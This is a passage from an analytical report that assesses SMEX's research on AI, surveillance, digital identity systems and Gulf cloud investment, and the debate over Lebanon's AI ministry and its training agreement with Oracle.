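Those laws are the main subject of *Fear as a Form of Governance*, SMEX's October 2026 research on Egypt, Iraq and Tunisia. SMEX's summary describes governments that use telecoms networks, financial investigations, smear campaigns and vague offences, and that can decide after the fact what deserves punishment. Egypt has the most centralised system, while in Iraq power is split between Baghdad, the Kurdistan Regional Government and armed groups. The summary does not mention AI surveillance, and a government can suppress dissent without facial recognition.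 But where almost any post or gathering can become an offence, a system that identifies everyone present gives prosecutors far more people they could charge.

### Arabic models and the states that would build them

SMEX also sees a benefit in Gulf investment in AI. Western companies built most of the AI that people in the region use, and it often misreads their languages, as Meta's moderation of Arabic has shown. Models trained in the region could handle Arabic dialects, Kurdish, Farsi and Turkish better. SMEX thinks this could improve healthcare, education and moderation, and even protect free expression.

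This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the article, because the organisations with enough money to train a large Arabic model are mostly the ones SMEX distrusts. One of them, the Saudi company Humain, is already building a large language model, according to *In the "AI race" human rights should not be left behind* (2025) by the Gulf human rights group GC4HR. A model could process every Saudi dialect well and still give no answers about Saudi political prisoners. Better Arabic would also make it more useful for surveillance, because software that detects sarcasm in a Gulf dialect can be used to find critics as well as abuse. SMEX asks for "vigilance, transparency, and strong safeguards" but does not say who should build or check the models. Releasing them openly would help, since outsiders could then test which topics they are blocked from discussing.

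MGX is investing alongside OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank in Stargate, the $500 billion American AI infrastructure project announced in January 2025. In its most speculative claim, SMEX suggests that this could let Gulf governments influence how foundation models (large general-purpose models that other products build on) are trained, and that the models' output might then play down the experience of oppressed groups or leave out criticism of Gulf states.

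SMEX offers no evidence that this has happened, and it doesn't explain the most important step. Investing in data centres doesn't by itself give MGX a say in what data a developer uses or how it trains a model to answer. MGX would also need something such as a contractual right, a seat on a board that decides these questions, or enough financial importance that the developer feared upsetting it. SMEX reports that Oman's sovereign fund has bought a stake in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. A stake in a developer is a more direct route to influence than a stake in its data centres, though a small shareholder may still have none.

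Commercial pressure seems more plausible than investor pressure, since a company that wants to sell its model to Gulf governments may adapt it to their laws without being asked. Researchers could look for such changes by asking a model the same questions about Gulf politics in Arabic and English, inside and outside the region, and comparing versions over time. Finding a change would still not prove that an investor had caused it. SMEX ran no such test, so the Stargate claim is best read as a warning.

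### Digital identity

National identity systems store the face images that facial recognition needs. In *The Digital ID Landscape In the GCC*, written for SMEX, Abrougui, Daouk and colleagues (2021) used laws and other documents to examine these systems in all six GCC states. Privacy International, a British campaign group, funded the research.

Bahrain launched its programme first, in 2007, and Kuwait and Saudi Arabia launched theirs in 2020. The systems let people prove their identity online, usually with a card number and a phone, and then use government services. This is verification, the less dangerous use of biometrics. Kuwait requires a selfie. In the UAE, people can avoid the face check by going to a kiosk with their identity card. Bahrain and Qatar use cards that check a fingerprint on the card, which can reduce the need to send biometric data elsewhere.

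Abrougui and colleagues worried more about how much data the states collect and what else they might do with it. A Bahraini law of 2006 allows the chip on an identity card to hold iris scans, fingerprints, DNA data and "any other information or data". All six states lacked independent oversight. In Bahrain, the justice ministry had taken over the duties of the data protection authority. The study does not show that police use identity records for facial recognition, but the exemptions it found for government agencies are so broad that the law would do little to prevent it.

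The study's most concrete examples are of discrimination. Saudi Arabia's Absher app lets a male guardian grant or refuse a woman permission to travel, and shows him a log of her trips. The guardianship rules existed before the app, but the app made them easier to enforce. Kuwait's stateless *bidoon* cannot get the civil ID that people need to open a bank account or work legally. Manual labourers may have fingerprints too worn for a scanner to read.

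SMEX made four recommendations to GCC governments:

- Pass strong data protection laws, narrow their "national security" exemptions, and let people appeal to an independent body.
- Set up independent oversight of the identity systems and the data in them.
- Build privacy into the systems, collect less data, and give people control over who sees it.
- End discrimination against women, migrants, refugees, stateless people and people with disabilities, and consult them.

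The UAE, one of the three states that SMEX had urged to adopt a general law, soon adopted one. But the law does not apply to government data or to personal data held by security and judicial authorities, so the state is largely exempt.

### Cloud regions

Aksel Eck's *Mapping Tech Companies' Cloud Expansion in the Gulf* (SMEX, 2024) examines where data is stored. Eck searched company announcements, government websites and news reports for the Gulf projects of six American companies (Amazon, Equinix, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle) and three Chinese ones (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent). He found two data centres from before 2018 and 28 investments from 2018 to April 2023. Of those investments, 12 were in the UAE and seven in Saudi Arabia. American companies made 22 of them.

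The total combines single data centres with cloud regions, which usually contain two or three centres each, and includes projects that companies had only announced. It shows a rush to invest but does not measure how much computing power the Gulf gained.

Eck argues that data falls under the law of the country where it is stored, and that companies typically store it in the nearest data centre. Gulf governments would therefore gain legal power over data from across WANA, including countries with few data centres of their own. Saudi Arabia's data protection law makes exceptions for security and for "the Kingdom's reputation". State-linked firms also help run the services. For example, Google operates its Saudi cloud region, but a subsidiary of Aramco, the state oil company, sells the service to customers there.

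The premise about storage is the weaker one. Eck writes that cloud providers copy data to several places and that its location is "extremely unclear". He leaves the question of how much data from the rest of the region will end up in the Gulf to future research, so the study does not establish its largest claim. A government that seizes a server also learns little from it if the data is encrypted and only the customer holds the key.

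Eck also cites a former Twitter employee whom an American court convicted in 2022 of passing dissidents' personal information to an aide of the Saudi crown prince. The case shows how much the Saudi state wanted this data. But the state got it through an insider, which suggests that keeping data out of the Gulf would not by itself protect dissidents.

The study asks technology companies to:

- assess the effect on human rights before entering a new market, have outsiders check the assessment, and publish it;
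- state who is liable when local authorities enforce weak privacy rules, and support users prosecuted for political reasons after a privacy breach;
- explain how they handle government demands for user data, resist improper ones, and tell the users affected where the law allows;
- publish the number of demands from each country and how often they comply, or share this confidentially with civil-society groups if publication would endanger staff.

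It asks other civil-society groups to document abuses and put pressure on the companies. It calls on the United States to finish its national plan on responsible business and to pass a law like France's duty of vigilance, which makes large companies identify and prevent human rights harm by their subsidiaries and suppliers. SMEX's 2025 policy brief repeats these demands in shorter form. The brief also fairly concedes that governments commonly control data stored within their borders, and says the Gulf states' record is what makes this alarming.

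SMEX seeks leverage through the US government and shareholders, and neither publication makes requests of the Gulf governments. This makes sense because civil society has little influence in the Gulf. But an American law would cover only six of the nine companies. If the law made those six withdraw, Gulf states could turn to Huawei or Alibaba, whose links to Chinese surveillance also worry SMEX. Eck does not say how to avoid this.

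### The appeal to Google's shareholders

SMEX had already tried to influence Google through its owners. After Google announced its Saudi cloud region, 39 human rights groups called on it to abandon the plan. In 2022 the campaign group SumOfUs asked shareholders of Alphabet, Google's parent company, to back a human rights assessment of such sites. The proposal failed, but SMEX took comfort in the support of 57.6 per cent of independent shareholders and blamed the defeat on a share structure that gives company insiders extra votes.

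The proposal returned in 2023, when SumOfUs asked Alphabet's board to commission a report on the human rights impact of placing data centres in countries of concern, including Saudi Arabia, and how the company would reduce the harm. SMEX and Access Now, another digital-rights group, were working on ways to influence the shareholder vote, according to SMEX's description of a session for the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations meeting on internet policy. SMEX thought the outcome could set a precedent for other cloud companies. Access Now publicly urged Alphabet shareholders to support the proposal.

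Shareholders rejected the proposal. Alphabet's *2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2023) records 1.67 billion votes for and 11.07 billion against, or about 13 per cent in favour. The total includes insiders' extra votes, so it doesn't show what ordinary shareholders wanted, only that a shareholder proposal could not force Alphabet to act while its insiders were opposed.

Google answered that "an independent human rights assessment was conducted" for the Saudi region and that it had acted on the findings, according to the text of the proposal published by the Investor Alliance for Human Rights (2023). Google had published neither the assessment nor the actions it took, and Eck adds that it had not named the assessor. Alphabet did not respond when the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre asked for comment in May 2023. Google may have taken useful precautions, but without the assessment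 nobody outside the company can tell whether it considered, for instance, what its staff should do if Saudi police demanded a dissident's files.

The other companies mostly said their investments would help local customers and governments. Microsoft said that its region in Qatar would help customers "meet local compliance and policy requirements", and Oracle promised to support Saudi Arabia's economic plans. A local region does help a hospital that must keep its records in the country, but SMEX objects that the same local rules give the state access to other people's data.

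### The governments' case

Gulf governments present AI mainly as a way to depend less on oil. Saudi Arabia made reducing that dependence the aim of Vision 2030, the national plan that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched in 2016. The UAE followed with a national AI strategy in 2017, promising better education and government and more "community happiness". The law firm Crowell & Moring writes in *The Middle East's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence and Data Security* that Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar have strengthened their digital rules to give foreign investors a predictable and trustworthy environment.

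Eck accepts that oil revenue is volatile, and SMEX acknowledges "immense economic potential" in its article. But the economic case does not settle the argument about surveillance, because a country can build data centres and still require police to get a judge's permission before they use facial recognition to search for someone.

Emirati authorities speak of "proactive safety", meaning that software spots a threat before anyone gets hurt. Cameras can help police find a suspect or a missing child. To judge whether a system like Oyoon justifies the loss of privacy, residents would need to know how many crimes it has helped solve, how many people it has wrongly flagged and whether police have used it against peaceful critics. SMEX's article gives no figures on any of these.

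The governments also cite their ethical commitments. When Saudi Arabia hosted the Internet Governance Forum in 2024, it promoted responsible AI through a Riyadh declaration. Relatives of detained activists spoke on a panel at the same forum. The official video of the panel disappeared from the UN's online archive soon afterwards, and SMEX does not say who removed it.

*A Mapping of National AI Strategies Across Select SWANA Countries*, published in September 2026 by the campaign group Digital Action, is the most recent check on such commitments. It covers eight states, including Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Some had set up oversight bodies or begun drafting AI laws, but safeguards remained "weak, voluntary, or simply absent", even in the countries furthest along in adopting AI. Digital Action found that enforceable rights, independent oversight and ways for people to get redress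 were insufficient. The findings support what SMEX has said since its 2023 overview, but they aren't wholly independent confirmation because Afef Abrougui led the research.

The Saudi and Emirati data protection laws are binding, but they contain security exemptions and leave out much of what the state does with data. Voluntary ethics principles cannot fill that gap, because someone the police have wrongly identified cannot enforce them in court. Digital Action's announcement does not discuss the security exemptions.

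The Arab Monetary Fund's *National AI Strategies and Preparedness in the Arab Countries* (2026) considers the same strategies from the governments' perspective, comparing the goals of eleven Arab states, including all six GCC members, with their preparedness to meet them. A government could do well on this measure without having any rule on when police may use facial recognition on crowds.

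## Lebanon's AI ministry, foreign technology deals and missing safeguards

The Lebanese state is much poorer than those in the Gulf. SMEX worries that it collects sensitive data and signs technology deals without enforcing the laws that should protect people. SMEX made this criticism years before Lebanon had an AI minister.

### Cameras and biometric records

In December 2017 the telecommunications ministry moved to require biometric registration for prepaid SIM cards. Lebanon had awarded a contract for biometric passports in 2015 and announced biometric residence permits in 2017, and the cabinet had given several security agencies complete access to telecoms data. In *A Brief History of Personal Data Collection in Lebanon*, Bitar (2017) argued that anyone with access to all these systems could follow a person from the border, track their car through number-plate recognition, and see their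 phone and browsing records. (SMEX's site dates the article 18 December, but a later SMEX report gives 16 December.)

SMEX reported in 2016 that Beirut's municipality had approved a $36 million network of about 1,850 cameras at 350 points, with no clear legal framework. The network was far smaller than Dubai's. In *Mapping surveillance cameras in Beirut on OpenStreetMap* (2020), SMEX asked volunteers to help map the cameras. By then, according to SMEX, the municipality and a security agency were arguing over who had the authority to operate them.

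Bitar described what the state could do but gave no example of an agency combining these records to track someone. The government later scrapped the SIM plan.

### Why biometric cards would not stop the fraud

Lebanon's 2017 election law required magnetic voting cards. The cabinet then decided to replace them with a biometric identity card that people could also use for other government services, at an estimated cost of $134 million. Gebran Bassil, then foreign minister, said the new card would make it harder to vote with a forged card or with someone else's. The government had too little time to introduce the card, and parliament dropped the requirement before the May 2018 election.

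Robehmed and Baker (2021), in *The Future of Biometrics and Digital ID in Lebanon*, a SMEX report that Privacy International funded, compared the proposal with the fraud that observers had documented. A fingerprint check can establish that the person at the polling station is the registered voter. In the main kinds of fraud on record, that was already true:

- Party representatives accompanied voters to the polling station, and sometimes behind the screen, to press them to vote a certain way.
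- About 8 per cent of polling stations had no screen positioned to keep the vote secret.
- Parties took people's identity cards before election day in exchange for money or services, then returned them on the day to make sure of their votes. They could do the same with a biometric card.

Biometrics can also help remove dead or duplicate voters from an electoral roll. This could be useful in Lebanon, where civil registries are mostly on paper, but European Union observers found widespread confidence in the 2018 voter list. Supporters of the card also hoped it would let people vote where they live instead of in their family's ancestral town. Robehmed and Baker replied that the registration rules were the obstacle. They backed a cheaper proposal from the Lebanese Association for Democratic Elections, an election monitor, to let people register where they live.

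The argument is convincing, but observers' records may understate impersonation because an impostor is harder to spot than a missing screen. Even Inkript, which sells biometric technology and had won most of Lebanon's biometric contracts, told SMEX that biometrics could reduce fraud in the voting procedure but not eliminate election fraud.

The report's comparison with Iraq is weaker. Iraq introduced biometric voter cards for its 2018 election, then ordered a manual recount after tests showed that its voting machines could be hacked. But the complaints were about the ballot scanners, and checking voters' fingerprints would neither cause nor prevent problems with those machines.

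The World Bank was preparing a $246 million safety-net project that included a database of recipients, and Robehmed and Baker also feared that a digital ID for aid could grow into a national scheme. Lebanon's data protection law offered little protection against this because it exempted ministries and security agencies. The Ministry of Economy acted in place of an independent data protection authority, and the law had not been enforced.

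The report asked the government to fight fraud through electoral reform, strengthen the law, ensure adequate infrastructure and be open about what it bought. It asked donors not to fund biometric ID as a remedy for electoral fraud, to consult everyone affected, to avoid over-centralising databases and not to make a digital ID a condition of receiving aid.

### An AI ministry or digital governance

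Kamal Shehadeh became minister of state for technology and AI in February 2025, alongside his job as minister of the displaced. His five-year strategy, LEAP (Launch, Apply, Advance, Promote), aims to make Lebanon a regional AI hub and one of the world's top 50 users of AI by 2030. Its first phase is meant to lay the legal and institutional foundations, so on paper it gives regulation more attention than the strategies SMEX criticised in 2023 did.

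L'Orient Today's *Tech alone won't save us* reports a critique of LEAP by two academics in Beirut, Fatima Abu Salem and Wissam Saade. Abu Salem called Lebanon a "data desert" that was also losing its skilled people. The two academics wanted the public to help shape the strategy, and recommended using small models that need little electricity rather than depending on large imported ones.

In September 2025 the cabinet approved a bill to turn Shehadeh's office into a full ministry. According to L'Orient Today's *The formation of Lebanon's new AI ministry has the tech community divided*, Najem objected that technology can only help a country that already has basics such as electricity, roads and public health, and that the money could be better spent elsewhere. Nicolas Farhat of Berytech, a business incubator, welcomed the ministry because AI involves all of government and needs "a clear reference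 point".

By mid-2026 Najem was arguing in L'Orient Today that Lebanon needs digital governance, not an AI ministry. He pointed to the memorandums, training schemes and conferences of the previous 18 months and asked, "What problem is this new ministry actually trying to solve?" SMEX had described the governance it wanted in its article on the Oracle agreement, which called for a strategy that would first define the mandates of ministries and regulators, then set priorities for infrastructure, data management and cybersecurity.

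This argument is stronger than the one about electricity because Lebanon already holds fingerprints and iris scans, which it needs to protect now whether or not the power stays on.

Shehadeh responded to the critics in L'Orient Today's *Lebanon's AI Ministry*. He has publicly argued, in part, that the ministry would build what Najem says is missing. In Nida al-Watan, a Lebanese newspaper, he listed five areas of work. The first was laws, institutions and a governance framework "based on consent and privacy", and the others included digital infrastructure and training. At an event reported by the American University of Beirut, he said AI could make public services faster and harder to corrupt, and called for unified data governance across ministries.

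Both men therefore want data governance but disagree about whether it requires a new ministry. One risk is that the same ministry would promote AI and write the rules for it. An independent regulator would reduce this risk. *Artificial Intelligence, real obstacles* (Nasrallah and Succar, 2025) describes a bill to create a similar body. In June 2025, two members of parliament, César Abi Khalil and Nicolas Sehnaoui, proposed a National Authority for Artificial Intelligence to monitor companies, protect privacy and set standards for acceptable use. There is no record of the bill advancing since.

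The ministry bill has progressed further, but slowly. The Lebanese broadcaster LBCI reported in July 2026 that parliament had sent it to the joint committees. Two days before their session on 9 November, Libnanews' *Ministère de l'IA* (2026) noted that the bill still had to specify the ministry's powers and resources. Members walked out of the session, and it lost its quorum before the vote.

Elias Bou Saab, the deputy speaker who chaired the session, blamed a disagreement over the powers of the new ministry and another ministry he did not name, according to MTV Lebanon. It was probably the ministry for administrative development, since Shehadeh's office had denied in July that the two overlapped, Al-Manar reported. Shehadeh said the committees had cleared up the question and that those who left had taken a political position. Ten days later, still minister of state, he attended another committee's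 discussion of a World Bank loan, MTV Lebanon reported.

Some of this may be ordinary rivalry between ministries. But Najem's question has some merit, because 14 months after the cabinet approved the bill, politicians still disagreed about what the ministry would do.

The government's AI plans have gone ahead without a full ministry. In January 2026 the World Bank approved $150 million for a Digital Acceleration Project in Lebanon, according to Executive Magazine. In August Shehadeh's office held a second round of ministerial consultations on a newer national strategy, "The AI-Native Republic", MTV Lebanon reported. Blocking the bill would not stop the state from using AI, so SMEX's demand for safeguards applies whether or not it passes.

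### The Oracle agreement

On 8 December 2025 Shehadeh signed a memorandum of understanding with Oracle to train 50,000 people over five years. He called the training a "free grant". The next day *Al-Akhbar*, a pro-Hezbollah newspaper, claimed that the state had handed public-sector data to a company that had long worked with Israel on military and security matters.

Shehadeh replied that the agreement involved no data exchange or access to public-sector information, according to L'Orient Today's *Shehadi defends deal with Oracle to train 50,000 Lebanese in AI* (2025). He said it covered only training in AI and in resource-planning software, which organisations use to automate and monitor their resources. Universities would help choose the trainees from the public and private sectors.

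SMEX saw the Oracle deal as a threat to digital sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to decide who runs its data and digital systems, and under whose law. SMEX argued that most of Oracle's training covers only Oracle's own products, so Lebanon could become permanently dependent on the company and face maintenance and update costs it can't afford. Oracle must also obey American law, which could lead it to remove content or stop providing services. SMEX asked whether the agreement dealt with future costs, but the terms were undisclosed.

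The concern about dependence is reasonable, because an official who has learned Oracle's resource-planning software has a reason to recommend it when a ministry needs a new system. But some of the skills would transfer to other companies' products, and the training could help someone in Beirut find a job. Publishing the course list would show how much of the training is specific to Oracle.

The training agreement does not support SMEX's further claim that Oracle's infrastructure "will serve as the backbone" of Lebanon's digital systems and host national data. People can learn to use cloud software on practice data without moving any public records. For Oracle to host national data, a ministry would have to choose an Oracle system, run it in Oracle's cloud, and put its records there. The training makes the first step more likely, but nothing Shehadeh has described commits Lebanon to any of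 them.

SMEX also argues that keeping data in Oracle's software "nullifies any actual ability to protect it". This is too strong, because a government can run a company's software on its own servers, or encrypt its data and keep the keys. The warning that people who don't pay are the product fits social media better than Oracle, which sells software to organisations. Free training is more likely meant to win customers, as SMEX suggests elsewhere in the article.

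The agreement's terms are secret, so SMEX can't show that it covers hosting, and the public can't check the minister's statement that it doesn't cover data. The government could settle most of the argument by publishing the memorandum.

SMEX presents Europe as the model, saying without a source that it "allocated about 200 billion dollars" to support its own software and a shift to open source. The closest match is InvestAI, which the European Commission launched in February 2025 to mobilise €200 billion for investment in AI. If SMEX meant InvestAI, the description is wrong, because the €200 billion was a target that relied heavily on private money, not a public budget for replacing American software. SMEX also cites the EU's fine of about €120 million against X. That fine was for breaking the Digital Services Act, so it shows that Europe enforces its rules for platforms but has little bearing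 on how governments should choose a software supplier.

### What SMEX asks of the state

In her report on Lebanon's October 2026 Internet Governance Forum, Ayyad wanted the state to enforce its 2017 access-to-information law and its data protection law before drafting AI legislation. If the access law worked, a journalist might be able to use it to obtain the Oracle memorandum.

Enforcing the data protection law as written would achieve less, because it exempts the ministries and security agencies that worry SMEX most. Robehmed and Baker had asked the government to strengthen the law, which would have to happen before or alongside enforcement. Otherwise, Lebanon would delay its AI rules for a law that barely restrains the state.

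The same problem affects SMEX's use of digital sovereignty, which helps people only if the law also limits what their own state can do with their data. Moving data from an American company to a Lebanese ministry could protect it from American law, but not from Lebanese security agencies or leaks. At the forum, Brigadier General Jamal Qashmar of General Security, the agency that gathers intelligence and issues passports, said that protecting the nation now extends to its cyberspace and data. Ayyad warned that this approach could expand surveillance without independent oversight.

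Kataya called for mandatory public consultation on SMEX's behalf in a session SMEX organised at the forum. In the same session, Layal Saqr, a lawyer, called for a genuine partnership between civil society and the state instead of token participation. The consultations on the "AI-Native Republic" strategy usefully brought ministries together, but that does not give the public a right to comment.

SMEX asks the government to assess each technology grant for its strategic value, its security and privacy risks, the company's record and the law that governs it. It doesn't say who should do this or whether the results should be public. Both matter because a minister who has already announced a grant has little reason to find fault with it.

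SMEX took its wider complaints to the UN's Universal Periodic Review, in which states examine one another's human rights records. It made two submissions on Lebanon with partners and lobbied diplomats in Geneva. *Human rights in the digital context in Lebanon*, a summary by SMEX and the Association for Progressive Communications of their joint submission, says that Lebanon accepted 179 of the 297 recommendations from its previous review but failed to implement many of them. It asks for transparent consultation on plans to expand internet access. Its other main recommendations concern telecoms, media law and online violence, and none is specifically about AI.

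In its review of 2025, published two days after the Oracle signing, SMEX said it had told the UN's special rapporteur on counterterrorism that technology companies should stop selling AI services to governments. This much stricter demand came in a submission mainly about Palestine and the Gulf, but SMEX's summary doesn't limit it to security uses. If it applied to Lebanon, assessing AI deals one by one would have little point.

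The state has done little of what SMEX asks. Speakers at the 2025 Lebanon Internet Governance Forum called for a national AI strategy centred on people and rights, according to the forum's *Report of the Seventh Annual Meeting*. A year later the government was working on a new strategy, but Ayyad found that it was still not enforcing the data protection and access-to-information laws, and that its new online platforms still had security breaches.
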